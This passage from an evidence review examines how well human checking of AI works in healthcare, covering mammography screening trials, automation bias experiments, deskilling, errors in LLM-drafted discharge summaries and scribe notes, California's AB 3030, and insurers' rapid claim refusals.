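Radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and no loss of specificity. This is the best evidence so far that having a person check AI output can work better than the process it replaces. The researchers did not measure reading time, so the 44% refers only to the number of readings.

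The effect on interval cancers is less certain. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show a reduction.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. If both groups had had 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding more cancers benefits women only if those cancers would otherwise have caused harm, and some in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, never would. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without it. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the additional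 in situ cancers were high-grade and that the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase, which makes overdiagnosis less likely but does not rule it out.

All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists commenting in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) add that the trial covered one round of screening and that American clinics usually have one reader per mammogram. Those clinics have no second reading to eliminate. MASAI also had no group in which AI read alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the human check.

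### An alert after the radiologist's own reading

The German PRAIM study gives more detail on the check itself, because the software recorded when radiologists responded to an alert. The study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists who read their mammograms used AI.

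The software tags the least suspicious examinations as normal and gives the radiologist no opinion on the uncertain ones. It shows an alert for the most suspicious examinations only if the radiologist calls them normal. The alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

This division of labour can work even if the AI is less accurate than the radiologist overall. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports an earlier simulation of the same approach, in which the AI alone was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive and 2.0 points less specific than a radiologist. When the simulation used the AI's answer only where the AI was confident, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone.

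In PRAIM, radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 women, under 1% of the AI group. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. In the Scottish study described earlier, the software flagged about 12% of women, and under 1% of its flags led to a cancer diagnosis. Two people had already read the Scottish images, so fewer cancers remained to be found, but the PRAIM software also raised alerts for a much smaller share of women.

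Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is probably too strong, because another radiologist also read each examination and might have found some of them. Researchers will not know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct until two to three years of follow-up are complete.

The radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and found 20 cancers among them. That is about one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Whether software should clear such images without a radiologist depends largely on how one weighs a missed cancer against unnecessary recalls.

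The normal tag may have made radiologists less watchful. The software also scored examinations in the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the result. Among the examinations it rated normal, radiologists in that group found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations, or 23 per 100,000. In the AI group they found 20 in 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. The counts are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the gap may have another cause. In the AI group, radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those the software rated most suspicious.

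The main result is also harder to interpret because radiologists could choose which software to use. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked useful features. In the raw data, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group than in the comparison group (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000). After statistical adjustment, the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000) and a 17.6% higher cancer detection rate (6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000).

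The adjustment was necessary, and the result held under several alternative methods, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI's randomised comparison. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. The research team included staff from Vara, the company that makes the software.

### When the AI is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM report averages over many images, and the AI was right about most of them. Experiments with planted errors show how readers respond when it is wrong. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

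| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly. The table compares these results only with those for correct suggestions, so it does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

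*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI software's findings and once without. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a normal variation in an artery, as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

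Each of the three groups had only three readers, so it could be luck that the most experienced readers were never misled. The type of error may also have helped them. Unlike a missed aneurysm, a false mark shows the reader exactly where to look, and someone who knows the anatomy can recognise a normal variation there.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But the trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI, especially on a difficult image.

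In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. They changed the BI-RADS category about as often because they had overlooked a finding as because they had greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A trainee who becomes more confident without looking at the image again has not checked anything, but will still be recorded as agreeing with the software.

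### Better averages, worse errors

A screening programme can improve overall while its readers do worse on the images that the AI gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists classify 80% of images correctly on their own. With AI, they classify 88% correctly when its advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI errs:

| AI error rate | Radiologists' accuracy with AI | Change from working alone |
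|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86.8% | +6.8 points |
| 5% | 85.1% | +5.1 points |
| 14% | 79.9% | −0.1 points |
| 30% | 70.6% | −9.4 points |

The radiologists are equally easy to mislead in every row. They gain 8 points when the AI is right and lose 50 when it is wrong, so they benefit overall as long as it errs on fewer than 8 images in 58, or about 14%. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 30% of the main set of images. The results therefore don't contradict MASAI's, and they can't be used to predict how average accuracy would change in a screening programme.

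A good average can also hide a group of patients who are worse off with AI. In an invented example, if the AI were wrong for 4% of all images but 20% of those from women with breast implants, the same radiologists would reach about 86% accuracy overall but only 76% for the women with implants, whose images they would have read more accurately without AI. A hospital can detect this only if it breaks down its results by patient group.

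Errors may also be concentrated in the cases where a reader most needs help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review also cites work in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. So software that missed the patch on Ellen Marsh's lung could mislead her radiologist even if it had improved her department's readings on average.

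MASAI's design may have reduced this danger. Its readers looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks, the least experienced readers could not work alone, and two readers examined high-risk images. But the trial tested the whole procedure at once, so its results can't show which of these measures mattered.

### When cardiologists disagree with the software

When clinicians notice that the AI disagrees with them, they have to decide what to do. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) examined this in stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test that shows how the heart moves at rest and when exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Cardiologists use the test to look for signs of narrowed coronary arteries. The study compared cardiologists' readings of 854 scans with those of a system called EchoGo Pro.

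The software rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality. Of the rest, it agreed with the cardiologist on 512 and disagreed on 113, while the cardiologist reached no conclusion on the other seven. Most of the agreement concerned patients without signs of disease. The software agreed in only 38 of the 115 cases where it gave a result and the cardiologist saw disease. It also rated as high-risk 36 patients whom the cardiologist had cleared. Mahdavi and colleagues compared the two readings only with each other, not with a later diagnosis, so the figures do not show which was right.

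The researchers surveyed 61 UK consultants about hypothetical conflicts with AI tools, rather than observing how cardiologists handled the 113 disagreements. The consultants most often said they would order further tests. Others said they would seek a second opinion or review the patient's records. To take no further action, they said they would need to be, on average, 69% confident in their own diagnosis if they had found disease and the AI had not, and 65% confident if the AI had found disease and they had not.

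When consultants had diagnosed disease and the AI had not, those who trusted AI more required greater confidence in their own diagnosis before dismissing its advice. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a required confidence level about eight percentage points higher.

Respondents described more careful behaviour than participants showed in the planted-error experiments. They may have overestimated how carefully they would act, but they were also told that a disagreement existed, whereas a radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate opinion that could conflict with it. Ordering a further test after every disagreement would also have meant an extra test for 13% of patients in the sample, and some of those tests are invasive.

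The scans came from *PROTEUS* (2024), a randomised trial that failed to show that cardiologists with AI did at least as well as those without it. Sensitivity was 64.2% with AI and 55.1% without, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 22 points lower with AI to 40 points higher. Specificity was about 99% in both groups. The AI may have helped, particularly at centres that perform few of these scans, but the trial included too few patients with the disease to tell.

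### Loss of skill

People who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from a Polish colonoscopy study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, benign growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight them on the video. After doctors began using AI regularly, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from about 29% to 22%, according to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* ("Does AI 'deskill' doctors?").

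This was an observational study, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. For example, the patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have grown used to seeing a highlighted box and searched less carefully without it. Patients would still be harmed, but practice without AI might quickly restore the habit of searching carefully. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare the two groups when both worked without it.

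Trainees may never acquire the skill at all, a risk VietNamNet calls "never-skilling". The least experienced readers were also the easiest to mislead in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments. If AI slows the training of new radiologists, a hospital could have fewer people able to catch AI errors in ten years, even if today's specialists keep their skills.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Other proposals would use cognitive forcing with trainees or have them justify each decision to accept the AI's answer. VietNamNet notes that no clinical trial has shown that any of these measures prevents loss of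 skill.

Some doctors think medicine will adapt. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved over 15 to 20 years until they rarely needed to. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more cautious. He observes that clinicians are already uncomfortable when AI is unavailable, and asks which skills they need to keep.

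How much doctors need to be able to read images unaided depends partly on how often the software cannot help. In MASAI, software failures left 342 women in the AI group (fewer than 1%) without a score, and radiologists read their mammograms in the standard way. EchoGo Pro rejected 26% of the heart scans. Cardiologists diagnosed disease in 38 of those 222 patients (17%), almost the same share as in the whole sample. These patients needed a cardiologist who could read a scan without the software.

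## Checking notes, discharge summaries and patient messages drafted by AI

Checking an AI-drafted note takes much longer than reading it, and a doctor can sign the note without checking it. To check a doubtful sentence, the doctor has to search a medical record that may hold hundreds of entries, or remember what the patient said, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look at the scan again.

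Much of the recent evidence concerns discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital to explain why the patient came in, what happened and what should happen next. The patient's regular doctor relies on the summary, often without having seen anything else from the stay.

### How the software writes a draft

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested a drafting tool built into Epic's health record software. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, describe how it worked:

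1. An LLM summarised each eligible note longer than 500 characters.
2. A more capable LLM combined those summaries into one for each day.
3. It then described what had changed from each day to the next.
4. The software wrote the final narrative from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary and the daily changes.

Later steps could not recover a detail that the first step left out. Small and colleagues report that summarizing summaries also often put events in the wrong order. The tool worked in steps because the models of 2023 could process only a limited amount of text at once. Newer models can process more, so they do not need this workaround.

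*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts discharge documents for a hospital in Seoul. It avoids long records by using only the first emergency record and one other document, either the prescription list or the form that asks a specialist for an opinion. The researchers chose sources that were reliable and always available, but the draft can't include anything that staff recorded elsewhere.

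Fixed rules then add standard sentences that match the diagnosis. In one sample draft, these sentences state that someone explained the risk of wound infection to the patient. The system adds them whether or not it has evidence of that conversation, and only the staff who discharged the patient know whether it took place.

### Kinds of error

Drafts can contain invented facts. In the Korean study, one draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received.

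AI drafts can also attach a true fact to the wrong person, date or cause. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated primary care records. The software wrote that a clinician had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. The clinician had actually increased the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A reviewer who checked only whether the dose had increased would find the increase in the record and miss the wrong reason.

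Software can also expand abbreviations incorrectly. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If a cardiologist writes "MS" for mitral stenosis and the software expands it to "multiple sclerosis", the sentence still reads well. A later doctor who saw "MS" might have wondered which condition it meant, but the expansion hides the ambiguity.

AI summaries of patient records sometimes get a single word wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports on 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on such summaries. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a heart valve disease, as "severe" when it was moderate. That difference could influence a decision about surgery.

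Finally, the draft can leave something out. The table shows what a reviewer would have to do to find each kind of error.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A splint that nobody applied | Look for the procedure in the record |
| Wrong attribution | A dose increase with the wrong reason | Find the original note and read the reason |
| Wrong expansion | "MS" becomes "multiple sclerosis" | Return to the abbreviation and work out its meaning |
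| Altered detail | "Severe" instead of "moderate" | Compare the wording with the test report |
| Omission | No mention of kidney disease | Read the record and decide what the draft should contain |

### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer can check for invented facts by looking for the source of each statement in the draft, so a draft with 25 statements requires 25 lookups. To check for omissions, the reviewer has to start from the record, and if it has 400 entries, the draft could have wrongly left out any of them.

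The reviewer also has to decide which omissions matter, because a good summary leaves out most of the record. A missing entry is an error only if a later reader would need it. A reviewer who does not know that Ellen Marsh has weak kidneys has no reason to look for them in her summary. Linking each statement to its source makes additions quicker to check, but it does not point reviewers to omitted facts.

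Omissions also appear to be common. The physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient records reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Clinicians who did not know the source of each summary rated the AI versions less complete than the physicians', but about equally correct.

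A San Francisco study of 100 hospital stays, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also found AI summaries less comprehensive than physicians' summaries. But reviewers rated the AI versions more concise and coherent.

AI drafts are sometimes more complete than physicians' own versions, as the NYU and Korean drafts were. NYU's team based its prompt on a standard requiring a full account of the admission, treatment and discharge, and its AI drafts were about 25% longer than the physicians' summaries. Whether AI drafts are more complete depends partly on what a hospital asks the software to include and on how thorough its doctors' notes were before.

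### Which errors doctors corrected

In a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, researchers counted corrections by type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers assigned 153 children to documents that were either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

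Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only six of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

Both counts are small. If the reviewer caught or missed each error independently of the others, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the rates come from one department and could be quite different in another.

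A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice a symptom that the child never had. A wrong expansion misstates something that is in the record, so the doctor may recognise the topic and read on. Or doctors may have noticed some of the wrong expansions but not thought them worth correcting.

Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records meant for physicians. That is reassuring about this group of patients, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Children who go home from an emergency department also tend to have short records and few medicines. The same wrong expansion could do more harm to someone like Marsh, who has several conditions and whose next doctor will rely on the summary.

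The AI drafts had no measurable effect on the trial's main outcome, which was how well families' understanding of the visit matched the record.

### What editing does to a draft

Doctors make mistakes in their own summaries too. The San Francisco reviewers found an average of 1.82 errors in each physician-written summary and 2.91 in each unedited AI summary. A reviewer would have to correct about 37% of the AI's errors, without adding any, to bring the average down to the physicians' level.

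Doctors in the paediatric trial corrected 24 (55%) of the 44 errors of the two kinds described above. Similar reviewers could reduce the number of errors in the San Francisco drafts below the physicians' total but still leave most of the wrong abbreviations uncorrected. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software and counted different errors.

The NYU study directly compared physician-written and AI-written summaries after editing. Ten resident physicians worked on summaries of 100 general medicine admissions. For each patient, they had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one by the patient's own physicians and one by the AI, without knowing which was which. Eight senior physicians, also unaware of the source, then compared the edited versions.

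The senior physicians rated the edited AI summaries more complete than the physician-written ones and about equal overall, but found more wrong or invented content in them. In 200 comparisons, they judged the physician-written version freer of such errors in 52 and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physician-written version only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

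William Small, who led the study, discussed the result in terms of automation bias in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, warning that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The study does not quite support that explanation. The residents did not know which summaries came from the AI, so unless they guessed from the style, they could not have deferred to a text because a machine wrote it. The AI drafts may have had more errors before editing, or the residents may have questioned fluent writing less. The senior physicians saw only the edited versions, so the study cannot separate these possibilities.

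The residents were also editing summaries of other doctors' patients. A doctor who had treated the patient might have noticed more errors in the same three minutes, because they would already have known some of the evidence.

In the Korean study, six emergency physicians first wrote notes by hand for 50 test cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5, without knowing how each was produced.

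| | Unedited AI draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Median writing time | None | 32 seconds | 69.5 seconds |

Editing made the notes shorter and slightly less complete and correct. However, the raters did not agree closely about correctness, and they saw each AI draft six times, once beside each physician's notes. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the losses in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that editing made the notes more concise and had little effect on completeness or correctness.

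The NYU residents also did a lot of trimming, removing an average of 396 characters from each AI summary and adding 197. Deleting text can remove an invented fact but can't restore a missing one. A doctor who shortens a note may also cut something that a later reader needs. This would be a wrongful override, because the draft was right before the doctor changed it.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 AI drafts for errors and found six omissions and one invented detail, the splint and dressing. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented detail, but the least experienced left it in. When the researchers checked the handwritten notes for the omitted items, 21 of 36 had left out the same item. They concluded that the missing items were probably unimportant.

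They may be right, but 15 of the 36 handwritten notes included the item. If doctors and software tend to leave out the same things, review is also a weak safeguard against those omissions. The researchers checked the omissions against the handwritten notes rather than the edited drafts, so the audit doesn't show how often reviewers caught missing information.

In a trial in Kyoto, by contrast, editing improved AI drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 physicians to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. The edited drafts scored better than the documents written from scratch on most measures of quality, and the unedited AI drafts scored worst.

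The two results are compatible if the Seoul drafts were better before review. Song and colleagues had trained their model on 592 discharge cases from the same hospital, while the Kyoto system used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates. As the calculation earlier in this report showed, reviewers can improve the output of weak software more than that of strong software.

The Kyoto physicians also worked much more slowly, spending about six and a half minutes on each AI-assisted discharge summary, compared with a median of 32 seconds per note in Seoul. The documents differed in length and purpose, so the extra time doesn't prove that the Kyoto physicians checked better, but it gave them far more opportunity to open the record.

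AI assistance saved the Kyoto physicians about a minute on each summary and added about 53 seconds to each referral letter, although neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians wrote referral letters quickly without AI, so a draft could save them less time.

### Ten weeks on a hospital ward

At Stanford Health Care in California, 11 hospital physicians could choose whether to use AI drafts, unlike doctors in simulations, who are all given a draft and a fixed task. The software, MedAgentBrief, wrote a summary for each patient every night and emailed it to the physician. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, it produced 1,274 summaries over ten weeks in 2025, covering 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 57% of the final discharge documents.

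The physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 unedited summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators later judged that the instruction in that summary posed no risk.

Some omissions were unavoidable, because a draft written overnight cannot include what happened the next morning. Others, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), involved laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes, or details that the model failed to identify as important. A hospital can warn its doctors about missing overnight updates and results stored elsewhere. Physicians who know that the software never reads pathology reports, for example, can open them every time, but no similar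 rule would help them find the important details that the model missed.

The researchers write that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that none changed immediate decisions about care. But physicians supplied the list of omissions, so if a physician overlooked something, the researchers counted the summary as complete. The 25% is therefore a minimum, and it can't be used to work out what share of all omissions physicians noticed. Estimating that share would require independently comparing the drafts with the full records.

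Physicians' impressions of the time saved were unreliable. About two-thirds thought the software saved them time, and nearly a third thought it saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured savings were about three minutes or less and not statistically significant. Their impressions of how well they check the summaries may be no more accurate.

The physicians did report less exhaustion. Their average score on a burnout scale from 0 to 4 fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although two of the ten who answered the survey got worse. The study had no control group, so other changes on the ward may have contributed. The researchers suggest that the draft reduces mental effort by giving physicians a structure to work from. That benefit could be real even if the draft saves little time, but physicians no longer put together the account of the hospital stay themselves, and doing so may be how they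 notice that something is missing.

### Why edit counts do not measure safety

Hospitals can easily record how much their staff change AI drafts. NYU counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn each original into its edited version, then divided that number by the length of the longer text. Residents changed an average of 31.5% of each AI summary and 44.8% of each physician's summary. The AI summaries needed less editing by this measure, but they had more factual errors after editing.

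The number of characters changed is a poor measure of an edit's clinical importance. A doctor who corrects "severe" to "moderate" changes five characters, or about 0.25% of a 2,000-character summary. Another doctor could rewrite half the text for style and leave the error in place.

NYU also used a language model to estimate how much editing changed the meaning of each summary. The average change was 2.4% for AI summaries and 4.9% for physicians' summaries. This measure is less sensitive to style, but it still compares the draft with the edited text. Neither figure comes from checking summaries against the patient's record, which is the only way to find errors.

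Like the override rate, the number of edited drafts measures how often staff changed something, not whether they corrected the errors. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts but still missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong abbreviations.

A low number of edits is just as ambiguous, because staff may leave drafts alone when the drafts are good or when nobody is reading them. If edits fall after the first few months, the software could have improved, or staff could have learned to trust it or grown tired of correcting it.

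Doctors' ratings show how acceptable a summary looks to them, but a summary that omits an allergy may look entirely acceptable. In a study of 1,294 hospital stays reported by Imperial College London, 12 doctors assessed discharge summaries without knowing their source. They approved 92% of the AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. In the Dutch study, both reviewers trusted 85% of the AI summaries and 96% of the physicians'.

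To measure safety, a hospital needs someone to compare the unedited draft, the signed version and the patient's record. That person can count the errors in the draft, those the reviewer corrected and those the reviewer added. Counting each kind of error separately also helps, because the combined detection rate of 55% in the paediatric trial does not represent either of the trial's two kinds of error well.

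Such an audit could also show reviewers where to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that different kinds of error may occur in different parts of a summary. A doctor with three minutes to check a summary could start with the part where the hospital's own software most often makes errors.

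### Ambient scribes

An AI scribe drafts a note from a conversation, so the medical record may not contain the evidence needed to check it. If a patient says that she sometimes skips her blood pressure tablets and the scribe leaves this out, her doctor can't find the omission by checking her record and has to remember what she said. The doctor probably will when signing the note straight after the visit, but may not when signing 20 notes at the end of the day.

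The scribe can also attribute one speaker's words to another. Marsh's daughter might mention that she herself gets a rash from penicillin, and the scribe might record the allergy as Marsh's. A later doctor would then needlessly avoid a useful antibiotic. A reviewer who searched the record would find no earlier mention of the allergy, but this would be weak evidence of an error because people often report new allergies.

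The University of California, Los Angeles, ran a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties and about 72,000 patient visits in late 2024. The doctors used one of two AI scribes, Microsoft DAX or Nabla, or wrote notes as usual. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* (2025) reports that time spent on each note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds without a scribe. The reduction with DAX was not significantly greater than without a scribe. Doctors with either scribe reported about 7% less burnout.

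The doctors said the drafts occasionally contained significant inaccuracies, most often omissions. As at Stanford, their reports cover only the errors they noticed. John Mafi, the study's senior researcher, said the technology "requires active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

Compared with the group that had no scribe, Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. That figure already includes whatever checking the doctors did, and another half-minute of checking per note would eliminate the saving. A hospital that buys a scribe to fit in more appointments therefore has a reason to discourage the review that makes it safe. The extra half-minute would be acceptable if the hospital's goal were to reduce doctors' exhaustion.

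### Replies to patients

Software that drafts replies to patients usually works from the patient's message and selected parts of the record. A nurse or doctor can send the draft, edit it or start again. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the draft says yes. The nurse sees the question and a polite, plausible answer, but the kidney result that makes the answer dangerous is on another screen.

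A draft can also answer a patient's question correctly but miss the medical problem behind it. If Marsh asks about taking ibuprofen for a new pain in her chest, the right reply is to ask about the pain or tell her to seek urgent care. A reviewer who checks only whether the advice on ibuprofen is correct would not notice that the draft did neither.

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Primary care physicians answered patient messages using AI drafts, some of which contained errors, and sent many of the erroneous drafts unedited. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient would receive their replies, but they may also have been more careful because they had no other patients waiting.

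Errors in patient messages have fewer chances to be corrected than errors in discharge summaries. The doctor who receives a summary may question a strange diagnosis, but a patient who wrote because she did not know the answer may act on a wrong reply that evening.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

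The exemption has a sensible purpose. A nurse who checks Marsh's kidney function and rewrites the draft has taken responsibility for the answer, and a notice that AI generated it would mislead Marsh. Patients would also soon stop reading the notice if every message carried it.

There is much less evidence that reviewed messages are safe. Clinicians in the paediatric trial reviewed every document but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place. A nurse can read the whole ibuprofen draft and find nothing wrong, because it omits the dangerous fact. The exemption sets no minimum for what the reviewer must open or compare, so a hospital can qualify by having a nurse read each draft for a few seconds.

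The notice might also prompt Marsh to ask a pharmacist, who could ask about her kidneys, though it would not correct the advice itself. Without it, she will reasonably assume that a nurse who knows her history wrote the reply. A narrower exemption could apply only when the reviewer has checked the facts the advice depends on, such as kidney function for a question about painkillers. Regulators would find this harder to enforce than a signature, but a hospital could adopt it as its own rule and check the record system's log to see whether the nurse opened the kidney test result.

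## AI in coverage, claims and the allocation of care

Software that processes insurance requests can determine whether a patient gets the test that would lead to a diagnosis, even though it does not diagnose anyone itself. If Ellen Marsh's insurer wrongly refuses to pay for her follow-up scan and she goes without it, the mistake may go unnoticed until a cancer causes symptoms.

### From request to appeal

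A prior authorisation request typically goes through these steps:

1. The clinic sends the insurer codes for the diagnosis and the scan, often with notes and the X-ray report.
2. Software picks out the relevant facts and compares them with the insurer's criteria. It may apply a fixed rule, such as a list of diagnoses that justify the scan, or a model that estimates whether the request meets the criteria.
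3. The software approves the request, asks for more documents or passes the request to a person, sometimes with a recommendation to refuse.
4. A nurse may check the request, and a medical director (a doctor who works for the insurer) decides whether to refuse it.
5. The insurer sends its decision to the clinic and to Marsh, with a reason if it refuses.
6. Marsh or her doctor can appeal to the insurer and then, under many plans, to an independent reviewer.

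A mistake in the second step can decide the outcome. For example, the criteria may allow the scan only if a radiologist has recommended it, and the software may miss that recommendation in the X-ray report. A medical director who reads only the software's summary will then agree that the request doesn't meet the criteria, though opening the report could reveal the error in a minute.

An appeal can correct a wrong refusal, but only if someone has the time and knowledge to pursue it. Appeals are also a poor measure of how often an insurer is wrong. People are more likely to contest a refusal that looks mistaken, so the success rate of appeals probably overstates the error rate among all refusals. The number of successful appeals understates the number of wrong refusals because many patients never appeal.

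### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known example of a very short review involves a simple rule and no machine learning. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a system at the insurer Cigna. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain tests and procedures. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches, according to former employees.

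According to internal records used by the reporters, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 78 doctors over the two months. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

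Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

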